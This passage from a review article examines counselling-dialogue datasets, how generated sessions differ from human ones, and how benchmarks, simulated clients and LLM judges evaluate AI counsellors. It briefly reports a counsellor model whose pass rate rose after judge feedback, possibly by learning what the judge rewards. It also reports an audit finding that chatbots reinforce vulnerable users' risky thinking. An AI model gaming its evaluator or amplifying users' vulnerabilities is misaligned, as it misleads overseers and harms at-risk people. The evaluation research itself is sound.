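| Psy-Insight | "Reasoning" labels on therapist utterances | Unclear | 5,892 labels | Public, research only |

*Conversation Model Fine-Tuning for Classifying Client Utterances in Counseling Dialogues* (2019) shows that counsellors are willing to annotate their own sessions. Five professionals on a Korean text platform labelled every utterance by their own clients. The counsellors did not label their own utterances or give reasons for them.

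Psy-Insight is the public dataset most likely to include counsellors' own reasoning. Chen, Sun and colleagues count 3,061 reasoning labels in English and 2,831 in Chinese, although Pan and colleagues' comparison table marks the dataset as lacking reasoning about each turn. Much of the dialogue comes from books and blogs, so the therapist who conducted the session may have written some of the explanations. An editor or a language model may have written others, and a researcher would have to check the original texts to find out.

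## How generated dialogues differ from human ones

Developers who need linked sessions, symptom scores, detailed skill labels or reasoning traces usually have to accept generated dialogue, so they need to know its flaws. Reading samples is a poor way to find them, as Xiao and colleagues' test with human raters showed.

Suppose a model writes a counselling session from a plan in which the client feels better by the end, and after fifteen exchanges she does. The wording is natural, and a real client might have left in the same mood, but this client would have felt better whatever her counsellor asked. A model trained on thousands of such sessions could learn roughly when clients improve without learning which replies help them.

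Gong and colleagues call the missing quality process fidelity. A dialogue has it if the client's distress changes over the conversation much as a real client's would, and if those changes depend on what the counsellor does. Fluent wording and a plausible ending are not enough, and neither is the close match between preset scores and self-reports in LongCounsel-8. (Huang and colleagues use "fidelity" for something else, the skill with which a counsellor carries out a therapy.)

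### Emotional arcs in CBT sessions

*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares generated CBT dialogues with RealCBT, a set of 76 sessions that the researchers transcribed from YouTube and Vimeo. The sessions last 16 minutes on average. The researchers compared the 58 sessions about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships with ten separate samples from CACTUS, each with the same mix of problems.

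They scored emotion with a dictionary that rates words from −1 to 1 on valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited or agitated) and dominance (how much in control). Software traced each speaker's emotional arc by scoring ten words at a time, moving forward one word with each step.

Human counsellors varied their tone more than generated ones. The standard deviation of their valence within a session averaged 0.147, compared with 0.129 for generated counsellors, and the difference was statistically significant in all ten comparisons. Generated counsellors were also more positive throughout, with an average valence of 0.31 compared with 0.23.

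In the generated dialogues, only the counsellors were emotionally flatter than their human counterparts. Valence varied slightly more among generated clients than among human ones (0.152 against 0.131), although the difference was significant in only one of the ten comparisons. The clearer difference was that generated clients returned to their usual valence about a fifth faster than human clients after an emotional shift, which held in every comparison.

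Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the arcs of different sessions rise and fall together. The correlation between real and generated clients' valence was 0.014, which they take as a sign that models fail to reproduce real arcs. But the correlation between one real client and another was 0.015, so by that measure real clients also fail to reproduce real arcs. The correlation between generated clients was 0.215, which is still low but suggests that CACTUS clients follow a common course that real clients don't.

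Some of the "real" clients may have been acting. The researchers' search terms included "CBT role play", and they judged credibility partly by a video's views and likes, which can't show whether a client is genuine. Of the 58 clients, 93 per cent had a positive attitude to the session, whereas attitudes in CACTUS are roughly balanced. The researchers also compared speech with text, and used a dictionary that scores words individually, so "happy" gets the same score in "I'm not happy" as in "I'm happy". These problems could explain some of the smaller differences, but they don't obviously explain why generated clients recover faster.

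### Shorter sessions and easier clients

In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) studied what clients do in a conversation, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to give each client utterance one of 14 labels in up to 500 dialogues per dataset. One of the generated datasets, PsyDTCorpus, contains 4,760 Chinese dialogues meant to reproduce an individual counsellor's style. The last five columns of the table give the share of client utterances with each label. A backchannel is a brief sign of listening, such as "mm".

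| Dataset | Client's words | Average turns | Short answer | Backchannel | Request for advice | Positive emotion | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KokoroChat | Counsellors in role-play | 35.5 | 16.5% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| AnnoMI | Speakers in demonstrations | 36.1 | 15.1% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| PsyDial-D4 | GPT-4o | 37.8 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| PsyDTCorpus | Language model | 18.1 | 3.0% | 0% | 5.4% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
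| CACTUS | Language model | 15.0 | 2.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| CPsyCounD | Language model | 7.9 | 2.2% | 0% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| SmileChat | Language model | 5.6 | 1.2% | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.1% |

Generated dialogues in the table average between 6 and 18 turns, while the human and human-derived ones average 35 to 38. These averages can overstate the gap, because half of AnnoMI's dialogues have 23 turns or fewer and a few very long ones raise its average. PsychEval, which isn't in the table, has about 24 turns per session. Length is also the easiest difference to remove, because developers can ask a model for longer dialogues. Gong and colleagues told their models to write long conversations and got an average of 87 utterances.

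The clients' behaviour is harder to correct. People playing clients often answer in a few words or just show that they are listening, which generated clients hardly ever do. Generated clients give full descriptions, report feeling better and, in three of the four fully generated sets, ask for advice far more often than people do. In the fourth, CACTUS, clients make few such requests and show almost as much resistance as those in KokoroChat, perhaps because CACTUS gives some of them a negative attitude.

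Length doesn't fully explain the differences. The dialogues in PsyDial-D4 are as long as the human ones, but its clients give about a third as many short answers as those in KokoroChat and express positive emotion more than twice as often.

Generated clients also say too much too soon. Qi and Inaba divided each dialogue into five equal parts and compared the length of the clients' utterances. KokoroChat's clients started with short utterances, wrote longer ones as they opened up, and became brief again towards the end. In most generated sets, and in PsyDial, the longest utterances came in the first part. An AI counsellor trained on dialogues that start this way is less likely to learn how to draw out someone who begins with "I don't know, I'm just tired."

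Generated counsellors often end their replies with a question. In PsyDTCorpus, 67.4 per cent of counsellor utterances end in a question mark, and in CPsyCounD 43.9 per cent do. Many follow the same pattern of a sympathetic sentence and then a question. Qi and Inaba give no matching figure for human counsellors, so it is uncertain how much more often the generated ones ask questions, but a client who was asked a question in two replies out of three might feel interrogated.

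The labels are less reliable than the table's decimals suggest. Two crowd workers who checked 389 client utterances agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the model at about 0.55. The largest gaps, such as those for backchannels, are too wide for labelling errors to explain. The figures for resistance are less dependable, partly because they are small and partly because counsellors playing clients may resist less than real clients do.

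### When clients recover, and in how many ways

Gong and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with ten datasets. They used ESConv as the human reference, alongside AnnoMI, PsyDial, four published generated sets and three sets they generated themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna gave each utterance one of 38 emotion labels, and software converted the clients' labels into distress scores from 0 to 1.

Clients in ESConv first reach low distress a little past the middle of the conversation, on average, and stay there for about half of their remaining utterances. About half of the total fall in distress comes in the last fifth of the conversation, although Gong and colleagues describe the recovery as gradual. Some of this late fall is probably politeness, because the study counts gratitude as a low-distress emotion and so treats a client who writes "thank you so much, bye" as recovered.

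In ESConv, 67 per cent of conversations end on a positive emotion. The figure is higher in CACTUS (78 per cent), in SimPsyDial, where one copy of GPT-4 plays the client and another the counsellor (84 per cent), and in PsyChain, which several models wrote together (88 per cent). Only 48 per cent of PsychEval's sessions end positively, but this isn't a fault, because its clients are supposed to improve over six to ten sessions and the study treats each session as a separate conversation.

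Clients first switch from negative to positive roughly 40 per cent of the way through conversations in both ESConv and one of Gong and colleagues' own sets. The published timings are the sixth turn in ESConv and the sixteenth in the other set, but conversations in that set are about three times as long.

Gong and colleagues found that CACTUS clients changed between negative, neutral and positive states only about half as often as ESConv clients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the valence of CACTUS clients varied at least as much as that of real clients. These findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a client who moves once from despair to hope covers a wide range but changes only a few times. A direct step from self-doubt to hope is among the most common changes in CACTUS.

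Clients' distress also follows less varied patterns in generated dialogues. Gong and colleagues sorted the distress curves into five groups, such as early resolution, late recovery and unresolved high distress. ESConv has conversations in all five groups, with no more than 30 per cent in any one. In PsyChain, 57 per cent show a steady decline from high distress, and in PsychEval 56 per cent show persistent moderate distress. More dialogues from the same generator would mostly add more of the same curves. But AnnoMI, whose conversations were all spoken by people, has 64 per cent in one group, so a narrow range can also come from collecting one kind of conversation.

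The generated counsellors also use a narrower range of strategies. PsychEval's counsellors choose from 4,577 skills, yet when GPT-5.6 Luna sorted their utterances into ESConv's eight strategies, 94 per cent were questions or suggestions. In ESConv itself, the two most common strategies make up 44 per cent. Eight categories are crude, but most of the variety in PsychEval's skill list still seems not to show in what the counsellors visibly do.

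### Measuring responsiveness

A more difficult question is whether clients respond to their counsellors at all. Gong and colleagues' measure takes three consecutive utterances: one from the client, the counsellor's reply, and the client's next one. It asks how much the reply helps to predict the client's next state once the present state is known. A distressed client is likely to be distressed a moment later whatever anyone says, so only the extra information counts:

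I(X; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(y, x, y′) × log₂ [p(y′ | y, x) ÷ p(y′ | y)]

Here y is the client's present distress (low, medium or high), x is the counsellor's strategy or emotion, and y′ is the client's distress in the next utterance. The sum covers every combination of y, x and y′. The fraction is the probability of y′ given both y and x, divided by its probability given y alone. If knowing the counsellor's behaviour doesn't help predict the client's next state, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

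Suppose every client is highly distressed, and the counsellor affirms half of them and questions the other half. If 60 per cent calm down after an affirmation and 40 per cent after a question, the measure is 0.029 bits. A wider gap between the two percentages would give a higher figure.

This raw figure can be misleading because conversations have stages. Counsellors tend to ask questions early and make suggestions late, and clients tend to feel better late. Suggestions would then predict calmer clients even if both sides were only following a timetable. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the counsellor's labels among moments that have the same client state and fall in the same fifth of the conversation. Shuffling keeps the timetable but breaks the link between a particular reply and what the client says next. They repeat this many times and subtract the average:

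responsiveness = observed figure − average figure after shuffling

The subtraction also removes the small positive value that chance alone produces in a limited sample. The result still measures only how well the reply predicts the change and does not prove that the reply caused it.

| Dataset | From counsellor's strategy (thousandths of a bit) | From counsellor's emotion (thousandths of a bit) |
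|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| AnnoMI | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| PsyDial-D4 | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| CACTUS | 39.9 | 9.4 |
| PsychEval | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| SimPsyDial | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| PsyChain | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Gong and colleagues, one model | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Gong and colleagues, two models | 3.5 | 1.6 |

In the earlier example, ESConv's 39.1 would mean that about 62 per cent of clients calm down after an affirmation and 38 per cent after a question. PsyChain's 4.0 would mean about 54 and 46 per cent.

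Gong and colleagues conclude that generated dialogue is consistently less responsive than human dialogue. Every generated set scores significantly below ESConv for the counsellor's emotion. For strategy, however, CACTUS and PsychEval do not differ significantly from ESConv, while AnnoMI, which has human speakers, scores significantly lower.

They attribute the high scores of CACTUS and PsychEval to one model writing both sides from a plan. When the plan includes a client insight, the model can write the question that leads to it, so the two utterances fit together although neither speaker has responded to the other. PsyDial's high scores probably have a similar cause, since GPT-4o was given the counsellor's later replies when it filled in the client's. This explanation is convincing, but it means a high score can't establish that a client is responsive. A low score is more informative, although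 people giving a demonstration can also produce one, as in AnnoMI.

ESConv is also an awkward standard for comparison, because its supporters talk about their own lives in 12 per cent of their utterances, something professional counsellors generally avoid. Gong and colleagues had to translate the Chinese datasets into English before labelling them, which may have obscured some emotions. They checked their labels against those of two other language models (kappa 0.64 to 0.68), but not against human labels.

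The holders of Xinling could run a cleaner test, because they have both the original conversations and early versions of PsyDial in which GPT-4o had replaced the clients' messages but nobody had yet revised the counsellors' replies to fit. Comparing the two would keep the counsellor, language and medium the same and change only who wrote the client's messages.

### Attempts to close the gap

The simplest fix is to instruct the model to write better dialogue. Gong and colleagues wrote instructions for each weakness and compared 100 GPT-4o conversations with and without them. Telling the model not to let clients recover on schedule moved the start of recovery from 26 to 38 per cent of the way through the conversation, closer to ESConv's 56 per cent. Telling clients to react to the counsellor's last message had much less effect. Responsiveness to the counsellor's emotion rose from 1 to 2 thousandths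 of a bit, and responsiveness to strategy rose from 7 to 13 thousandths, about a fifth of the way to ESConv's level. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instructions closed less than 15 per cent of either gap.

The instructions told clients to improve less after a mistimed or formulaic reply, but never told the counsellor to give one. The counsellor's instructions may have been the ones to change, because if every reply is warm and competent, even a perfectly responsive client has little reason to improve less. Adding clumsy replies on purpose would be an easy way to test this.

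Another fix is to have separate models play the client and the counsellor, which removes the problem of shared authorship because neither can write the other's next utterance. But it didn't produce responsive clients. Gong and colleagues' two-model set has some of the lowest scores in the table. Conversations often ran to the limit because the models failed to end them, and the client sometimes started acting as a counsellor. Only 20 per cent of conversations ended positively, against 84 per cent in SimPsyDial, which also uses two models. The instructions probably explain much of that difference. Gong and colleagues told their clients to be sceptical of suggestions and stay with their feelings, while SimPsyDial's counsellor asks clients to sum up how they have improved.

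*MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) divides the counsellor's job further, among eight models. One writes a CBT plan for the session. Five others each draft a reply using a different technique: reflection, questions, solutions, reassurance that the client's experience is normal, or information about the problem. A seventh picks the techniques that suit the moment, and the eighth combines the drafts into one reply.

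Seven psychologists preferred MAGneT's dialogues to those of a single-model method in 77 per cent of comparisons. That method used the Psych8k prompt with a small model, Llama 3 8B, so the result does not show that MAGneT's dialogues are better than the Psych8k data, which were derived from recordings. A single larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored higher than MAGneT on the automatic measures. Dividing the work among agents seems to compensate for a weak model, which makes it less useful now that much stronger ones are available.

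The paper also suggests that the CBT plan may make the counsellor rigid and weaken the bond with the client. But removing the plan raised the bond score only from 5.01 to 5.05 out of 7, which was not significant. Removing the model that picks techniques significantly lowered the score, to 4.90.

MAGneT changes little about the client, who still has a profile and one of three attitudes. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) tries to give clients more psychological structure. It starts from 76 graphs that represent the private sessions of Ong and colleagues' six clients. Each graph uses arrows to show which psychological processes strengthen or weaken others. Dana's graph might have an arrow from fear of mistakes to rereading, and another from rereading back to fear.

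The graphs contain no personal details, so one graph can be used to invent many clients. For example, a graph about difficulty with new responsibilities was the basis for both a chef settling into a new restaurant and a widowed father balancing work and family. GPT-4o wrote 760 dialogues from the graphs, the invented client profiles, and counselling strategies taken from the original sessions.

Four clinicians ranked the Graph2Counsel dialogues against three other generated sets. Graph2Counsel came first on every quality. For authenticity, its average rank was 1.43 out of 4, compared with 2.22 for CACTUS and 3.99 for MAGneT, which was last almost every time. Its lead was tiny for specificity to the client, where it averaged 1.79 and the runner-up 1.84. The ranking included no human dialogues, so it doesn't show how closely Graph2Counsel resembles them.

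It's also unclear how much the graphs contributed. When an LLM judge compared dialogues written from the graph, from a profile based on the graph, or from both, none was clearly better. The clinicians found even some of the strong dialogues formulaic or rushed. One reason may be that 91 per cent of a graph's processes appear in the dialogue, so about 20 turns have to cover most of what came up in an hour. Each graph also describes a single session and stays fixed throughout it, so it can't show a client's fear weakening halfway through or how the client has changed by the next week.

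Qi and Inaba address this by planning what each side does before a model writes the words. They had a model label every utterance in 1,006 highly rated KokoroChat sessions with a dialogue act, such as an open question, a short answer or resistance. They then trained a small model to predict the full sequence of acts from a short summary dialogue. This model plans a full session from an existing short dialogue in SmileChat, CPsyCounD or PsyDTCorpus, and a larger model writes the session, using the plan as a loose guide.

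Two LLM judges gave the original dialogues an average of 2.36 out of 5. Asking only for a longer version raised this to 2.43. Using a sequence planned for a different dialogue raised it to 3.41, and using the dialogue's own sequence raised it to 4.24. More than half of the gain over plain lengthening therefore came from having a human-like sequence, whether or not it was planned for that dialogue.

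The plan makes the conversation more varied, but it fixes the client's acts before the counsellor has said anything. If the plan calls for resistance at the twentieth turn, the client resists even if the counsellor has just said something helpful. The writing model can depart from the plan, and only 58 per cent of the acts in the finished dialogues match it in order. But the judges did not assess whether the departures were responses to the counsellor.

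The planner also has hand-written rules that favour agreement, positive emotion and thanks from clients late in the session. Those rules could bring back some of the easy cooperation that Qi and Inaba criticise in other datasets.

Three psychology undergraduates judged 50 pairs of dialogues, each with one expanded SmileChat dialogue and one from professional counselling books. They preferred the book dialogue in 46 per cent of judgements and the generated one in 28 per cent, and called the rest a tie. Authors choose and edit book dialogues to show counselling at its best, so the comparison was a demanding test of quality but a weaker test of realism. The judges might have preferred both kinds of dialogue to a real session with a tired client and a few poor questions.

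## What can be concluded from a test of an AI counsellor

A developer who knows how generated dialogue differs from human dialogue still has to decide what a good score on it means. Getting from "this model scores well" to "this model counsels well" takes four premises:

1. The cases in the test represent the clients the model will see.
2. The simulated client reacts to the counsellor as a person would.
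3. The judge's scores track clinical quality.
4. The test spans the time in which counselling works.

Some conclusions don't require all four conditions. A developer who only wants to know whether a model asks too many questions can mostly ignore the fourth. The claim that clients would get better requires all four, and strength in one can't make up for failure in another. For example, even a perfect judge is of little use if the client was going to recover whatever the counsellor said.

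### What current benchmarks measure

Two live tests appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI, a leading conference on artificial intelligence. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI counsellors on simulated clients, and *Ψ-Arena* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges, including reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. Each judge reads a summary of a CBT case and the latest exchange, then has to prefer the counsellor's reply from the source case to either one or four bad replies. Language models wrote the bad replies to illustrate 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who doesn't listen or a loss of hope.

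| | CARE-Bench | Ψ-Arena | PRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 6 counsellors | 8 counsellors | 16 judges |
| Cases | 500 profiles from published Chinese cases | 100 profiles from PsyQA posts | 118 CBT cases of six sessions |
| Simulated client | Qwen2.5-Max | GPT-4o | None |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | The models under test |
| Human check | Two psychologists scored 100 dialogues; average consistency with the judge 0.72 | Two psychology graduate students ranked 30 dialogues; average kappa with the judge about 0.70 | Three CBT practitioners read 200 pairs and chose the intended reply in 86, 92 and 94% |
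| Top result | DeepSeek-R1, with 3.96 out of 5 for alliance and 4.39 out of 5 for skills | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an 84% pass rate | 76.7% correct |

The 84 per cent pass rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Ψ-Arena doesn't fit the paper's definition of a pass. GPT-4o scores each conversation from the viewpoints of the client, a supervisor and the counsellor, and a pass is supposed to require meeting the threshold on all three. Claude met the supervisor's threshold in only 47 per cent of conversations, so it can't have met all three in more than 47 per cent. The published figure probably comes from a combined score.

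The result also depends heavily on the prompt. Without instructions to act as a counsellor, the same model passed 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o had the highest pass rate at 44 per cent. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to run the test again. Both live tests used AI counsellors from early 2025 or before, so the test designs are now more informative than the rankings.

### The cases

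CARE-Bench does best on the first premise. Wang, Sun and colleagues began with more than 1,500 published cases, with clients ranging from primary-school children to people near the end of life, and chose 500 balanced by topic and personality. For each of five personality traits, at least 150 clients are at each end of the scale.

This variety let them compare results for different kinds of client. The AI counsellors did worse with clients who were less open to new ideas, less conscientious, less agreeable or more prone to negative emotions. They also did worse with children under 12 and with male clients. Psychologists who read the low-scoring transcripts found that the AI counsellors kept telling volatile clients to calm down and gave tasks too early to clients who doubted that anything would help.

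Unlike a typical caseload, CARE-Bench's set of clients is balanced, so its average score doesn't estimate how a model would do in any particular clinic, although a clinic could reweight the results to match its own clients. CARE-Bench also depends on published cases, as PsychEval does, and balancing can't add clients nobody has written up.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues avoid that problem by taking their profiles from posts by people asking for help online. But a post contains much less information than a case report, and GPT-4o had to extract a personality, a cultural background and an emotional state from each one, so the profiles probably contain a fair amount of guesswork.

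### The simulated client

CARE-Bench also specifies its simulated clients' behaviour more carefully. Ten psychologists talked with the clients and noted what was realistic or unrealistic, and the researchers turned these notes into an average of five rules per client. Under one rule, a disagreeable client first disputes the counsellor's suggestions and later reveals a sense of helplessness. The model playing the client checks each reply against the rules before sending it.

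Two psychology professionals then talked with 50 of the clients, with and without the rules. The rules raised the average rating for authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25 out of 7, and the rating for challenging the counsellor from 3.83 to only 4.08. The clients therefore seemed convincing but not very demanding.

These ratings measure whether the simulated client seems real to an expert, which is easier to achieve than reacting as a real client would. A stronger check would take moments in real transcripts when the counsellor said something clumsy and compare the simulator's next reply with the real client's.

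Ψ-Arena's clients are less suitable for testing a counsellor's effect. Their instructions take them through three phases: building trust, sharing personal information and exploring solutions. In the last phase the client may express hope and ask about next steps. A client who follows these instructions will tend to become more hopeful even with a mediocre counsellor.

GPT-4o also fills in the client's satisfaction form after playing the client. All eight counsellors met the client's threshold more often than the supervisor's. Zhu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the client scale's focus on empathy and personal interaction, but a cooperative simulator could produce the same result.

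Gong and colleagues found similar evidence in generated dialogue, where simulated clients' moods often depended very little on what the counsellor had just said. The second premise is therefore the weakest of the four for tests that last a single conversation.

### The judge

PsychEval's quality scores show how hard it is to interpret a judge's scores. Pan and colleagues had a language model score their own dataset and eight others. The table gives the model's scores for CBT competence and working alliance, with approximate session lengths calculated from their counts.

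| Dataset | Main source of the counsellor's words | Words per session | CBT competence | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychEval | Language model | 2,240 | 9.19 | 7.26 |
| PsyDial-D4 | Counsellors, then revised by GPT-4o | 1,220 | 4.47 | 4.15 |
| Psy-Insight (English) | Books, blogs and scraped text | 110 | 4.40 | 2.25 |
| Psy-Insight (Chinese) | Books, blogs and scraped text | 290 | 4.32 | 4.97 |
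| SimPsyDial | Language model | 810 | 1.96 | 4.87 |
| CACTUS | Language model | 410 | 1.41 | 6.08 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Language model | 810 | 1.35 | 6.16 |
| CPsyCounD | Language model | 310 | 1.30 | 5.43 |

PsychEval scores about twice as high as PsyDial on CBT competence, although PsyDial's counsellor utterances were adapted from real ones. Pan and colleagues say this confirms that PsychEval captures precise clinical interventions.

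PsychEval's CBT counsellors have a plan, a list of CBT skills and a case report to follow, so their sessions probably contain more recognisable CBT than PsyDial's. But PsyDial's counsellors are mostly client-centred, so a low CBT score is not a sign that they counsel badly.

Longer and more explicit text could also raise the score. PsychEval's sessions have nearly twice as many words as PsyDial's, and a counsellor who announces the agenda and explains the homework in full gives the judge more to reward. A real counsellor who has seen the client five times might do the same with "Shall we start with the emails?" Explicitness is harder to rule out than length. SimPsyDial and PsyDTCorpus have much longer sessions than Psy-Insight but less than half its CBT score, so length alone can't be the explanation.

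The judge might also prefer prose written by a model. The CBT scores are evidence against a general preference of this kind, because the four model-written datasets other than PsychEval score lowest in the table. The alliance scores fit it much better, since three of those four datasets score higher than PsyDial and both halves of Psy-Insight, and SimPsyDial scores just below the Chinese half. But generated counsellors also tend to be more positive, and a judge without this preference could mistake their warmth for a stronger bond. A narrower preference for the style of GPT-5, which wrote PsychEval, would be consistent with both sets of scores.

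The available scores can't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by cutting PsychEval's sessions to PsyDial's length, having GPT-5 rewrite PsyDial's counsellor utterances without changing what they do, and asking CBT clinicians to score all the versions blind. The human review in the later version of the PsychEval paper can separate the explanations only if the raters also scored PsyDial under the same conditions.

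Pan and colleagues also designed their own measure, on which PsychEval scores 7.36 and the runner-up 4.48. One of the measure's four parts is long-term strategy, and a single-session dataset can hardly score well on that.

### Improvement between sessions

The same judge estimates clients' symptoms, and Pan and colleagues calculate the change in score from each session to the next. In PsychEval, the depression score falls by an average of 0.45 per session, and self-acceptance rises by 0.14. In the English half of Psy-Insight, the only data they compare it with, depression falls by 0.10 and self-acceptance falls by 0.19.

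PsychEval's depression score averages 1.87. If it falls steadily over a CBT case of seven or eight sessions, the average client starts at about 3.3 and finishes at about 0.4, which is close to having no symptoms. The plan for each case leads towards a successful ending, so the scores probably reflect the recovery that the generator was instructed to write. They are a reasonable check on whether the sessions form a coherent story, but provide no evidence that this kind of counselling would help a person.

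One of the published changes may be for the worse. The score on an anxiety questionnaire rises by 0.28 per session, and a higher score on the original questionnaire means more anxiety. The tables mark the other symptom scales as better when lower but leave this one unmarked, so the researchers may have reversed the scoring. Anyone using the figures should check which way the scale runs.

### Choosing training data with a judge

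A judge's preferences do more damage if its ratings are used to select training data for the next model. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to rate 50 conversations from each of five Chinese datasets for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. They built their training data from the two datasets that scored highest, CPsyCounD and PsyDTCorpus.

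Language models wrote both winning datasets, whereas most of the dialogue in Psy-Insight, one of the datasets they beat, was not model-written. The team that built CPsyCounD also developed the rating method. The judge's alliance scores in the PsychEval paper would have supported the choice, but its CBT competence score for Psy-Insight's Chinese half was more than three times as high as for either winner. Which dataset looks best can therefore depend on the scale used.

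The researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite 2,040 of the conversations as motivational interviewing and trained three small models on 2,000 of the rewritten versions. Two graduate students coded 30 conversations between these models and researchers playing clients, along with 30 translated conversations from AnnoMI. The two sets received similar overall ratings, mostly close to 4 out of 5.

The models did less well on counts of individual behaviours. Complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client said, made up 24 to 31 per cent of the models' reflections and 37 per cent of the human counsellors'. The models also tried to persuade clients without permission about twice as often per conversation as the human counsellors did, although their conversations were only about a third as long. AnnoMI is also a lenient standard, because a random sample of 30 of its sessions would include about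 five low-quality ones on average.

Hu, Yang and colleagues are suitably cautious in describing their models as early-stage tools for supporting counsellors. But they didn't train a model on any of the rejected datasets, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 chose well.

### How good judges are

CARE-Bench provides the best evidence in favour of LLM judges. Averaged over the six counsellors, GPT-4o gave 3.58 for alliance and the psychologists gave 3.60. For counselling skills, the averages were 3.78 and 3.82. GPT-4o's scores were somewhat too high for the emotional bond (3.87 against 3.69) and too low for helping clients to change (3.43 against 3.60), but both GPT-4o and the psychologists rated this the weakest of the four skills. The counsellors were especially unlikely to point out contradictions in what clients said.

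In PRMB, the best judge preferred the source reply to a single bad one 86 per cent of the time, about as often as the least accurate of the three practitioners did. This fell to 67 per cent when it had to prefer the source reply to four bad ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues conclude that tests with pairs may overestimate how good judges are. But much of the fall comes from having to get four comparisons right instead of one. If the judge had an independent 86 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all four right only about 56 per cent of the time. The practitioners didn't attempt the harder task, so there is no human figure for comparison.

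The judges were better at spotting a therapist's misbehaviour than signs that treatment was making the client worse. Six of the best judges averaged about 86 per cent accuracy on pairs testing misbehaviour and 79 per cent on pairs testing signs of worsening. A client's loss of hope usually builds up over several replies, while a therapist devaluing a client is visible in one.

PRMB has weaknesses as a test of judges. Some of its source replies come from DiaCBT, where a language model wrote them, so part of the task is to distinguish replies a model was meant to write well from replies a model was told to write badly. The researchers also tried to show that judges that do well on PRMB pick better replies in practice. They measured the quality of those replies by how similar their wording was to a reference reply, and PRMB scores predicted it only slightly better than scores on a general-purpose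 benchmark did (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.63).

A judge that works well as an observer can become less reliable when a counsellor learns from its feedback. In Ψ-Arena, GPT-4o explained each counsellor's low scores, and the counsellor then repeated the conversation, using the feedback to revise its replies. GLM-4-Plus's pass rate rose from 39 to 94 per cent. It may have become a better counsellor or learned what GPT-4o rewards. GPT-4o gave both scores, and GLM-4-Plus wasn't among the four models whose dialogues the graduate students ranked. TherapyGym handled this better by having clinicians rate the model after training.

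The third premise is therefore partly sound. A judge that clinicians have checked on similar dialogues can roughly rank AI counsellors and catch obvious faults. Its scores are much weaker evidence when the dialogues differ in length, style or kind of therapy, as they do in the PsychEval comparison.

### The time span

CARE-Bench and Ψ-Arena give each client one conversation, which lasts 25 rounds in Ψ-Arena. PRMB's judges see summaries of up to six sessions but assess only the next reply. When a reply illustrates "increased problems after therapy", no actual increase has occurred, so the judge has to guess at the reply's effect.

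PsychEval and MusPsy cover whole courses of counselling, so developers can use them to test memory and follow-up. But no simulated client lives through the week between sessions. Whether sending two emails makes Dana less afraid depends on how people learn from experience, and a simulator can only produce what a language model predicts. Models are trained on a lot of text claiming that such exercises work, so a simulated Dana is likely to report that the exercise helped. Her recovery would mostly reflect the theory behind the treatment.

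For any claim about recovery, testing the fourth premise requires following real people over a period of weeks. Neither more simulated sessions nor LongCounsel-8's preset symptom scores can substitute for this.

### What simulation does well

Simulation still has advantages. It does not expose what patients said in confidence, and a bad reply hurts nobody. A developer can test every AI counsellor on the same 500 simulated clients, which no clinic could arrange, and can repeat the test overnight after changing the prompt.

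Unlike a fixed transcript, a live simulation can also test how the counsellor adapts to the client's responses. If a client rejects the counsellor's first suggestion, the test shows whether the counsellor asks why, gives way or repeats it.

Failures are also more informative than successes. An AI counsellor that can't cope with an easy, articulate client is unlikely to do better with a difficult one, whereas success with the easy client doesn't show how it would handle the difficult one. The main exception is a failure provoked by behaviour that no real client would show.

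### Audits and clinicians' ratings

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, an audit that looks for chatbot failures by simulating users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis. Each simulated user also has an aim, such as getting the chatbot to endorse something risky. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to the University of Oxford, the study covered nine leading models, 30 user profiles and 810 conversations, with more than 90,000 risk ratings.

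Concerning behaviour was widespread, though much reduced in newer models. It often built up gradually, as supportive replies reinforced the way of thinking that made the user vulnerable. In an experiment that could hardly have been run on people in a crisis, the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation and found that the later exchanges became safer.

The automated ratings agreed substantially with clinicians' ratings, which supports the third premise. The first premise matters less here because the users are meant to be difficult. As the University of Oxford points out, this also means the results don't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. The conversations lasted at most ten turns (Becker's Behavioral Health, *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*), so harms that develop more slowly could go unnoticed.

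Clinicians can also replace the LLM judge. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users to produce sessions with a chatbot for behavioural activation, which treats depression by getting people to do more rewarding activities. Clinical experts then assessed the sessions. This design strengthens the third premise but does not address the second, because the experts still read sessions with a simulated client.

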